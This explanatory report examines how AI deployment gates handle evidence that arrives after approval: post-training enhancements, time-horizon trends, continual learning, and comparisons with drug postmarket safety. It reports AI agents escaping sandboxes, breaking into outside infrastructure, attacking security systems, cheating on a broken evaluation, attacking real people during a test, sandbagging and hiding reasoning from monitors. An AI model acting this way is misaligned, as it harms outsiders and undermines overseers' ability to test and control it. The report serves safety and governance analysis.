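# How deployment gates for dangerous AI capabilities should handle evidence that arrives late

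## What is a deployment gate, and how can evidence arrive late?

A deployment gate is a decision point that an AI system must pass before a defined kind of use, inside or outside the company that built it. Before the decision, testers look for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without human help. Someone then weighs the results and decides whether the use may begin. That decision is based on what people know at the time, and some relevant evidence arrives only later.

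AI companies designed most of these gates themselves, and began publishing policies that describe them in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had such a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR. The approach they share is called "evaluation-gated scaling". A company states in advance the level of capability at which continuing without more protection could be too dangerous, and commits to add the protection or stop when it reaches that level (Pistillo, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, 2025). Legislators have since built on these policies in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, as GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

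### One gate from start to finish

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a gate in enough detail to follow step by step. OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But OpenAI still applied the 2025 threshold for cyber capability that September, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

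Suppose the model is new and the worry is cyberattacks. Testers first run automated evaluations, having decided beforehand what score on each would indicate trouble. A low score can result from a weak test as easily as from a weak model, so they use a version of the model that almost never refuses, on the strongest settings, inside the best available scaffold (software that lets a model act as an agent, taking many steps with tools). This effort to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation. If the scores leave doubt, human experts probe further, or outside evaluators run their own studies.

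The testers compare the results with a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous capability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring, access limits and security. OpenAI has two such thresholds for cyber capability. A model reaches "High" if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. Both thresholds exist to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

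The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also gets a second report that lists the ways harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the remaining risk. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The advisory group has no veto. Company leadership appoints its members and can decide without it.

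There are four possible outcomes. The group may find the safeguards sufficient and recommend release (go). It may propose narrower conditions of use (go with limits), as OpenAI planned for GPT-6 Astra, whose most advanced cyber functions were to reach only selected testers at first. It may ask for more evaluation while the release waits (hold). If a model has a Critical capability for which OpenAI has not yet worked out adequate safeguards, the rule is to halt further development (stop). Not every company has all four outcomes, and METR's comparison found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

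Critics have long complained that the thresholds are vague. Pistillo cites OpenAI's 2023 framework, where reasonable observers could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons meant. The 2025 wording is more specific, though "reasonably hardened targets" still leaves room for interpretation. If two people can disagree about whether the same test results show that a model crossed the threshold, later results will not settle the matter either.

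### From internal use to open weights

A model usually has to pass several gates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates three stages. During research, staff contain models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. For internal deployment, they test the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) and monitor it closely. For external deployment, the company adds protection against misuse at scale. External deployment also happens in steps. Developers first give access to selected partners, then open general access through their own servers, and in some cases release the weights (the numbers that training produces), so that anyone can download and run the model.

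These gates differ most in their reversibility, that is, in how much of the decision the developer can take back.

Internal use seems the easiest to undo, since the users are the company's own staff, but it can be extensive. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, with no plans to release it. Switching such a model off would not remove the code it had written or the data it had generated, some of which may already be in other systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules specifically for internal use. OpenAI requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish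 an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks, such as sabotage by the model, well beyond those it has already analysed in public.

Limited access comes next. The developer releases the model only to a short list of partners, so it knows whose access to revoke. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

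A developer can also withdraw a model from the general public if the model runs on the developer's servers. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes 18 days in June 2026 when two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide because of the US government. But withdrawing a model also cuts off harmless users, and it can't undo what an attacker has already done with the model.

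A developer cannot shut down or recall an open-weight model, because copies sit on other people's machines. OpenAI therefore counts a release of weights as a new deployment if the earlier reports no longer fit, even when the model has already passed the gate for hosted use. Its testers should then fine-tune the model themselves (train it further on chosen examples), since outsiders will be able to. Theft of the weights has much the same effect as releasing them, so a hosted deployment is reversible only while the weights stay secure.

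### Where late evidence comes from

Late evidence is information that bears on a gate decision but becomes available only after the decision is made. It has four sources: testing missed a capability, someone changed the system, a safeguard failed, or conditions outside the system changed. These sources differ considerably in how much a developer could have learned earlier by spending more.

A missed capability is one the model had all along. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its policy, kept in the policy's public change log, Anthropic (2026) reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, or prompting the model to reason in steps. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much, and the review records no missed dangerous capability. More work can close this kind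 of gap, but it takes time. Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation, and it then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. Sandbagging, where a model performs worse under test than in real use, is a more serious version of the problem, and more hours of the same testing won't necessarily fix it.

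The system can also change after the decision. A developer might test a model as a chat assistant and, six months later, let customers fine-tune it or connect it to new tools. These changes are called post-training enhancements, and they can leave the developer with a report that describes a different system from the one in use. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in use, and reviews a model again when a significant change makes the old reports inapplicable. A developer willing to commit the staff time and computing power can get some of this evidence before release by fine-tuning the candidate model itself and building the agent software. But it cannot test with techniques that nobody has invented yet, and those techniques can bring large gains.

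The best-known example of late evidence in 2026 came from failed safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that, during testing, OpenAI's agents breached internal systems and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta separately reported that models had escaped sandboxes in their own tests. People had trusted the sandboxes as safeguards. *Path to Astra* describes how OpenAI then took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the break-in and added bait, to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, took the bait in 56% of runs with its production safeguards off. OpenAI could apparently have built and run a test like this before the incident, but it got the idea from the incident.

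Finally, the world can change while the model and its safeguards stay the same. Suppose a model passes its gate when only a few expert groups could use it to cause harm, and a year later ready-made tools let many more people carry out the same attacks. No test on the day of the decision would have shown this, and forecasts and threat research can offer only educated guesses. Anthropic acknowledges this limit for its protections against chemical and biological misuse, saying that it cannot make guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers". Late evidence can also loosen a gate. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements, provided that this does not meaningfully raise overall risk, that OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly, and that it stays more protective than the rival.

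Anthropic's policy provides for regular review of some late evidence. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must review the internal deployment decisions it made between reports, including whether they still look reasonable given evidence that has emerged since.

### Two ways to be wrong

A gate can pass a dangerous system or hold back a safe one, and different people pay for the two mistakes.

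If a gate lets a dangerous system through, much of the harm falls on outsiders, such as Hugging Face, which was not a party to OpenAI's test. Holding back a safe system loses the developer sales and deprives its customers of a useful tool. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, warn that a 30-day government review could delay access to new capabilities for companies that rely on the most advanced models. Limits on use can also block useful work. OpenAI expects Astra's safety checks to stop some legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, so some flaws may stay open longer. Uncertainty is also a problem for businesses, and investors and executives quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) wanted rules instead of ad hoc decisions about access.

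A little arithmetic shows how the two errors trade off. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous even with its safeguards, *H* the cost of passing it if it is, and *D* the cost of holding it back if it is safe. Passing the system is the better bet only if

*pH* < (1 − *p*)*D*, which is the same as *p* < *D*/(*D* + *H*).

If *H* is a thousand times *D*, the gate should hold at any *p* above about 0.1%. Nobody knows these numbers for a real model, but reversibility clearly lowers *H*. A developer who can detect trouble and quickly withdraw a hosted system can therefore accept more doubt before releasing it than before releasing weights.

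The person deciding feels *D* in full but *H* only in part. The danger of a release also usually becomes apparent eventually, whereas there is no proof that a system was safe if it was never released. Anthropic argues that *D* has a safety component too, because if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Its first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. In 2026 it dropped the promise to reduce its own risks to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals did. The argument has some merit, but it could excuse nearly any release, since there is nearly always a rival. Anthropic itself described the situation as likely, not as one that had already arisen. When the comparison with rivals is a major reason for going ahead, the 2026 policy does require explicit approval from the board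 and from a separate trust that oversees the company.

Deployment gates are usually compared to drug approval. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that AI models should be released once they have been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). The comparison fits because a drug company also tests in phases, with a go/no-go decision between them, on a limited number of patients for a limited time. A regulator then weighs benefit against harm and can err in either direction. After approval far more people take the drug, and harms that were too rare or too slow to appear in the trials can show up. Hassett's comparison stops at approval, but the period afterwards is more instructive, because approved drugs sometimes prove more harmful than their trials showed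 and regulators keep records of these cases.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A pill's chemistry stays the same after approval, but a model can acquire new tools. The Food and Drug Administration can also refuse a drug by law, whereas the US executive order of June 2026 offers developers a voluntary framework. Under it, the government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nonetheless calls the system that followed "de facto" licensing. The administration had not published the framework when Conner wrote in October.

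That leaves much of the evidence about the strongest models with the people who build them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some researchers and employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said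 that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed for security reasons.

The sources are anonymous and Mills gives no test results, so the article is better evidence about how staff feel than about the models. Anthropic's spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face break-in supports this, because the agents responsible were still being tested.

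## How much can a model's capabilities grow after it has been tested?

A capability test records what a model did with one prompt, one set of tools and one budget, so a low score is only weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. The more a model can improve without anyone training a new one, the weaker that evidence is. The possible improvement ranges from almost none to a great deal depending on the task, and nobody has a general figure.

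### Ability that was there all along

Part of the shortfall can come from weak elicitation. This is hard to rule out in Anthropic's November 2026 trial of Claude Mythos 5.2 on biological research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card, the report that Anthropic publishes with a model. Most participants said they could not have finished their task in the 16 hours allowed without the model, but graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next biology threshold.

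But the teams also had "significant operational issues", which Anthropic traced to its product interfaces and tool use and not necessarily to the model, so the software may account for some of the low score. The model also had weaknesses, such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work, so it is unclear how much the scores would have risen with better software. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that this kind of trial will give advance warning of the model that does cross the threshold.

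Refusals can also hide what a model is able to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitoring program watched their actions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives figures for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, the model escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. But it refused in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, counting refusals as failures would lower the 45% to about 16%. A gate should use the higher number, because refusals are a safeguard that somebody may find a way past.

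Sometimes the test is broken. AISI once misconfigured a cyber evaluation so that no model could solve it. The model under test tried to cheat so persistently that it ran code on an outside service to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which triggered a security alert. If the model had given up instead, it would have left only a score of zero, which looks the same as a lack of ability.

### Improving a model without retraining it

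Post-training enhancements, such as fine-tuning, new tools and agent software, can make a model more capable after it has been tested. People can also let the model compute for longer or have several copies work together. These changes help with different tasks, and a ten-point gain on a maths test may be a much larger or smaller improvement than a ten-point gain on a quiz.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore proposed a common unit. They ask how much more computation the developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement, and call the answer the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

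1. Take a model that the developer trained with an amount of computation *C*, and measure its score *p* on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score *p\** of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C′*, the computation it would take to train a model that scores *p\** without the enhancement.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

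Take chain-of-thought prompting, where the prompt contains a few worked solutions and the model then writes out its reasoning before it answers. Google trained its PaLM models, which came in several sizes, on the same 780 billion tokens (pieces of text), so the computation behind each model is proportional to its number of parameters. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter model by more than moving up to the 540-billion-parameter model did. *C′* must then be larger than the computation that went into the big model, which gives

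*C′*/*C* > 540/62 ≈ 9.

The prompt needed no extra training, though writing out the reasoning made each answer up to ten times as expensive to produce.

The estimate of 9 is probably too high. Google trained the biggest PaLM model on too little data for its size. A model with a better balance of size and data would have scored higher with the same computation, which would have made the gain from the prompt look smaller. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the estimate with data from more recent models.

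Their work is a review of other people's published results, with no new experiments. Most of the enhancements they looked at were worth more than 5 times the training computation on some benchmark, and some were worth more than 20 times. A few examples, with the costs as Davidson and colleagues estimate them:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use |
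|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on factual, maths and date questions; no clear gain on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science and maths papers | Over 67 on hard maths tests; about 5 on science and engineering tests | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Generating 100 answers and letting a second model choose (verification) | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
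| Agent software that tests its own code and tries again (LATS) | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |

Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The review estimates that the computation for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so fine-tuning at 0.01% would cost about $5,000. Many organisations that can't train a frontier model could afford that. OpenAI tried this kind of fine-tuning on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss.

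The high running costs in the table would ruin a business that answers millions of questions a day, but someone who needs only one success can pay them. Davidson and colleagues cite results from AlphaCode, a programming system, in which a 300-million-parameter model that generated a million candidate solutions did better than a 9-billion-parameter model that generated a thousand. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much computation to train. Plain repetition also helps. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The 10% figure is correct, but it understates what a patient user could do, at least when the user can tell a success from a failure.

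Agents working together are harder to measure on this scale. The compute-equivalent gain compares an enhanced model with a larger unenhanced one, but for many agent tasks, no unenhanced model of any size could do the job. Groups can also do things that a test of a single copy would not show. The review describes a harmless example from 2023, in which Park and colleagues populated a simulated town with AI agents, one of which started with the idea of giving a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the agents passed on invitations and arranged to turn up together.

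These numbers may not carry over well to a gate in 2026. Extra training tends to improve a model broadly, whereas many enhancements help only in a narrow area, so a gain of 20 on arithmetic does not make a model as capable overall as one with 20 times the training. Researchers may also pick benchmarks on which their method does especially well. Nobody knew in 2023 how the gains from different enhancements combine. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns, in which case multiplying the separate gains would give far too large a total. Their rough curve-fitting produced a gain of 1,200,000 for one combination on a maths test, and they call some of their fitted estimates implausibly high.

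The baseline has also changed. A serious tester in 2026 starts with step-by-step reasoning, tools and agent software in place, as OpenAI's procedure requires, so the measured score already includes much of what the review counted as a gain. The 2023 figures are best read as an estimate of what a careless test would have missed at the time, and they don't measure how much a careful test misses now. However, larger models often benefited more from an enhancement than smaller ones, so the newest models may have more room to improve than the old results suggest.

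### One model, a month apart

A direct measurement would keep a model's weights fixed and repeat the same test months later with better methods. AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack, come fairly close. In April 2026 Mythos Preview completed a range called "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Tech Jack Solutions, which marks its figures as only partly verified. In May AISI reported 6 successes in 10 on that range, and the model also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

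The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence. With ten attempts each time, a rise at least that large would occur by chance nearly one time in five even if nothing had changed. The first completion of "Cooling Tower" is harder to dismiss. But AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model) in May, so the improvement may come entirely from further training rather than better methods, and the case can't show how much one fixed model's capabilities grow. It does show a practical problem for gates. Two versions a month apart had the same name, and an approval based on the April results would have been a poor guide to the May version.

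### Newer models and longer tasks

We have far better data on how quickly one model overtakes the last. METR measures a model's time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on every task, timed people on the same tasks, and fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

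*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the leading models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, a figure that had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's plot later showed a doubling every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the plot with tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but they were getting harder to measure.

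Each point on METR's graph is a different model, usually with new training behind it, so the trend doesn't show how much late evidence will raise the estimate of any one model's capabilities. It doesn't imply that a model with a ten-hour horizon at release will have a twenty-hour horizon four months later. The people who run a gate can use the trend to estimate roughly how soon a stronger model will arrive for a decision and how soon their current tests will be too easy for it.

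When tests are too easy for a model, they no longer show the upper limit of its capabilities. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had solved nearly everything in the test set. If a company had promised stronger safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, this result could not have shown that the model was below that threshold.

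Harder tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including task design.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller step in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, found that the doubling time changed by under 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because plausible systematic errors in the human completion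 times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A capability threshold depends on a model's position on the scale, which is therefore less well established than the pace of progress.

Performance is even harder to measure on tasks without a checkable answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. But they rated some newer models as borderline on this task, whereas models a year earlier had clearly fallen short.

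Benchmarks can also overstate what a model will do in practice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

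This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that treat benchmark horizons as a measure of ordinary office work. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a computer can check the result, and it is often easy to check whether an attack on software worked.

### Models that suspect a test

A low score is even weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model recognised the test and performed worse because of it. Models now often suspect that they are being tested, which gives them an opportunity to underperform. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技, which cites AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.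 OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

The 96% figure measures only the model's suspicion that it was being tested. It doesn't show how often that suspicion changed the model's behaviour, let alone that the model hid an ability. It also comes from a test of whether the model behaves well when it could do otherwise, whereas capability tests measure whether a model can do something at all. Many capability tests are obviously tests, and models still do the tasks. For example, they solve sets of maths problems that any capable model would recognise as an exam.

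Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined transcripts of Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts reached the level at which the readings connected that awareness to a concrete choice or action, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether the model's choices became better or worse, or by how much.

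A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, a task that tempted it to take an illegitimate shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, peralice calls it very tentative, and the added line was the one that had seemed most likely to matter in earlier tests. The line changed how often Fable 5.2 cheated, but the remaining 7% of runs show that the model was still able to.

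Suspecting that it is being tested doesn't always make a model more careful. In July 2026 an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people outside the task during one of AISI's cyber evaluations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test, and then attacked them. In this case, believing that nothing was real was associated with showing more dangerous ability.

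So far, test awareness is a stronger reason to distrust tests of behaviour than tests of ability. But one of the main ways of checking for hidden ability is getting weaker. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely (*Progress Report*, 2025). This method depends on the model doing its important reasoning in writing. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out its working, up from a previous best of about six minutes. OpenAI has also found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know they are being monitored.

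*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the AISI report behind these results, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated. Finding nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning would therefore be weaker evidence for a 2026 model than it was for GPT-5. There are other approaches, and AISI compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging in a December 2025 study. Testers can also use peralice's design and run the same capability tasks with and without signs that the tasks are a test. If the scores match, those signs probably made little difference, although a model that suspects a test in both conditions could underperform in both.

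### When the deployed model keeps learning

Every method so far applies to a model whose weights are fixed. Developers train the model, freeze its weights, test it and deploy it, and the weights then stay the same until the next update. With continual learning, the model would keep adjusting its weights while people used it, so the deployed model would gradually diverge from the one that passed the gate.

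*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot to show how a model can change after testing. CodeBot passes its tests and starts learning from its users. Some are security researchers discussing software flaws for good reasons, and after six months it knows much more about exploiting flaws than it did when tested. Others object when it refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate purpose, so it learns to refuse less. Nobody has attacked it or intended either change. New learning can also overwrite CodeBot's safety training, which is stored in the same weights as everything else.

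A model whose weights change after testing is different from a chatbot that remembers a user's name or looks something up in a document. The chatbot's weights stay the same. A developer can delete a harmful document, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

Oxford AIGI suggests drift limits as one response. A deployed model would have to stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and exceeding that distance would automatically trigger a new evaluation. Each evaluation report would also state how long its findings remain valid and which events end that period early. Developers would keep detailed logs of what the model had learned, and might separate the parts of the model that hold safety behaviour from the parts that learn.

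It is hard to decide what a drift limit should measure. Toolformer's fine-tuning took about a thousandth of the original training computation, yet on some tests it improved the model as much as using more than 20 times the original computation would have. On translation it had no clear benefit. A measure of how far the weights had moved, or of the average score, could easily miss a jump in one dangerous capability. The limit would have to apply to that capability directly, which means testing it repeatedly.

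Oxford AIGI points out that under constant testing, the tests become part of what the model learns from, so it may learn to pass them. A developer could avoid this by testing a frozen copy and keeping the results away from the live model, but the live model would keep changing during the tests. Oxford AIGI also hopes for tools that check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact after each round of learning. In January 2026, neither those tools nor continual learning at scale in frontier models existed in mature form.

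Expiry dates would be useful well before then, because enhancements can also make a frozen model's evaluation out of date. A list of events that trigger a new test works for changes the developer makes or hears about. A fixed date is cruder, but it forces a new test even when the developer doesn't know about an improvement made by someone else.

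## How often do approved drugs prove more harmful than their trials showed?

Nobody has counted how often AI models turn out to be more dangerous than their pre-release tests suggested, but researchers have made a similar count for drugs. About a third of the new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010 later received a new safety warning or came off the market, though nearly all of that third stayed on sale.

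### What a drug has to show before approval

A company normally tests a new drug on people in three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take it so researchers can find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it, which gives the first real indication of whether it works. In phase 3, researchers randomly assign several hundred to a few thousand patients to either the new drug or a comparison (a placebo or an existing treatment). A phase gate is the decision whether to continue from one phase to the next.

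The FDA then reviews the results to decide whether the drug works for a stated use and whether its benefits outweigh the known risks for the patients who would take it. It doesn't require proof that the drug is harmless, and it will accept side effects in a cancer drug that it wouldn't accept in a headache pill.

Most pivotal trials, the trials on which approval is based, enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017).

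### What happened to 222 approved drugs

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) tracked all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. These were 183 conventional pharmaceuticals and 39 biologics, which are medicines such as antibodies that manufacturers make from living cells. The study followed the drugs until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years each. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent warning) and safety communications (public notices about a risk).

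There were 123 safety events after approval, affecting 71 of the 222 drugs (32.0%). Only 3 of the events were withdrawals, while 61 were boxed warnings and 59 were safety communications. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years, during which doctors were already prescribing it.

A boxed warning usually leaves a drug on sale and changes who should take it or how doctors should monitor patients, and some safety communications concern fairly minor problems. The 32% is therefore not the share of approvals that the FDA got wrong. In AI gate terms, late evidence mostly turned a "go" into a "go with limits". Three drugs left the market, according to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals*. They were the anti-inflammatory Bextra, the bowel drug Zelnorm and the psoriasis drug Raptiva.

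Downing and colleagues also checked whether any characteristics known at approval were associated with later safety events. For each characteristic, they calculated a rate ratio, which compares how often these events occurred in drugs with and without it, after adjusting for the other characteristics.

| Characteristic at approval | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treats a psychiatric disease | 3.78 | 1.77–8.06 |
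| Accelerated approval | 2.20 | 1.15–4.21 |
| Biologic | 1.93 | 1.06–3.52 |
| Approval close to the review deadline | 1.90 | 1.19–3.05 |
| Review shorter than 200 days | 0.46 | 0.24–0.87 |

The intervals are wide, and these associations may not be causal. Still, the result for accelerated approval is unsurprising, because that route lets a company sell a drug based on an indirect measure, such as tumour size, while it gathers further evidence. The last row is more surprising, because drugs that were reviewed quickly had about half as many events. Downing's team suggested that some applications contain clearer evidence of safety, which lets the FDA finish sooner. If so, a fast review doesn't in itself suggest that a drug is less safe.

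A high count can also reflect close monitoring, as Downing told Pharmacy Times, though he added that many patients take a drug before its risks become clear. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 cancer drugs. Where the follow-up studies required under accelerated approval included a safety analysis, 12 of 13 drugs later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The studies presumably didn't make the drugs more dangerous, although the FDA may have asked for a safety analysis where it was already worried.

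Poor surveillance has the opposite effect. Reporting side effects to the FDA is mostly voluntary, and critics complain that reports are incomplete and late, so a drug with a clean record may still have harmed people without anyone linking the harm to the drug. Downing told Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, that his analysis could not show whether the FDA was finding the "right number" of events.

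### Newer drugs and other ways of counting

The share of drugs with late safety problems depends heavily on what researchers count. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) counted the same three kinds of event as Downing's team and extended the period to approvals through 2019. *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions* (Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues, 2023) included new or stronger warnings anywhere on the label and found a much higher share. So did *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of drugs for rare diseases.

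| Drugs | Number | What counted as an event | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| US approvals 2001–2010 (Downing and colleagues) | 222 | Withdrawal, boxed warning, safety communication | 32.0% |
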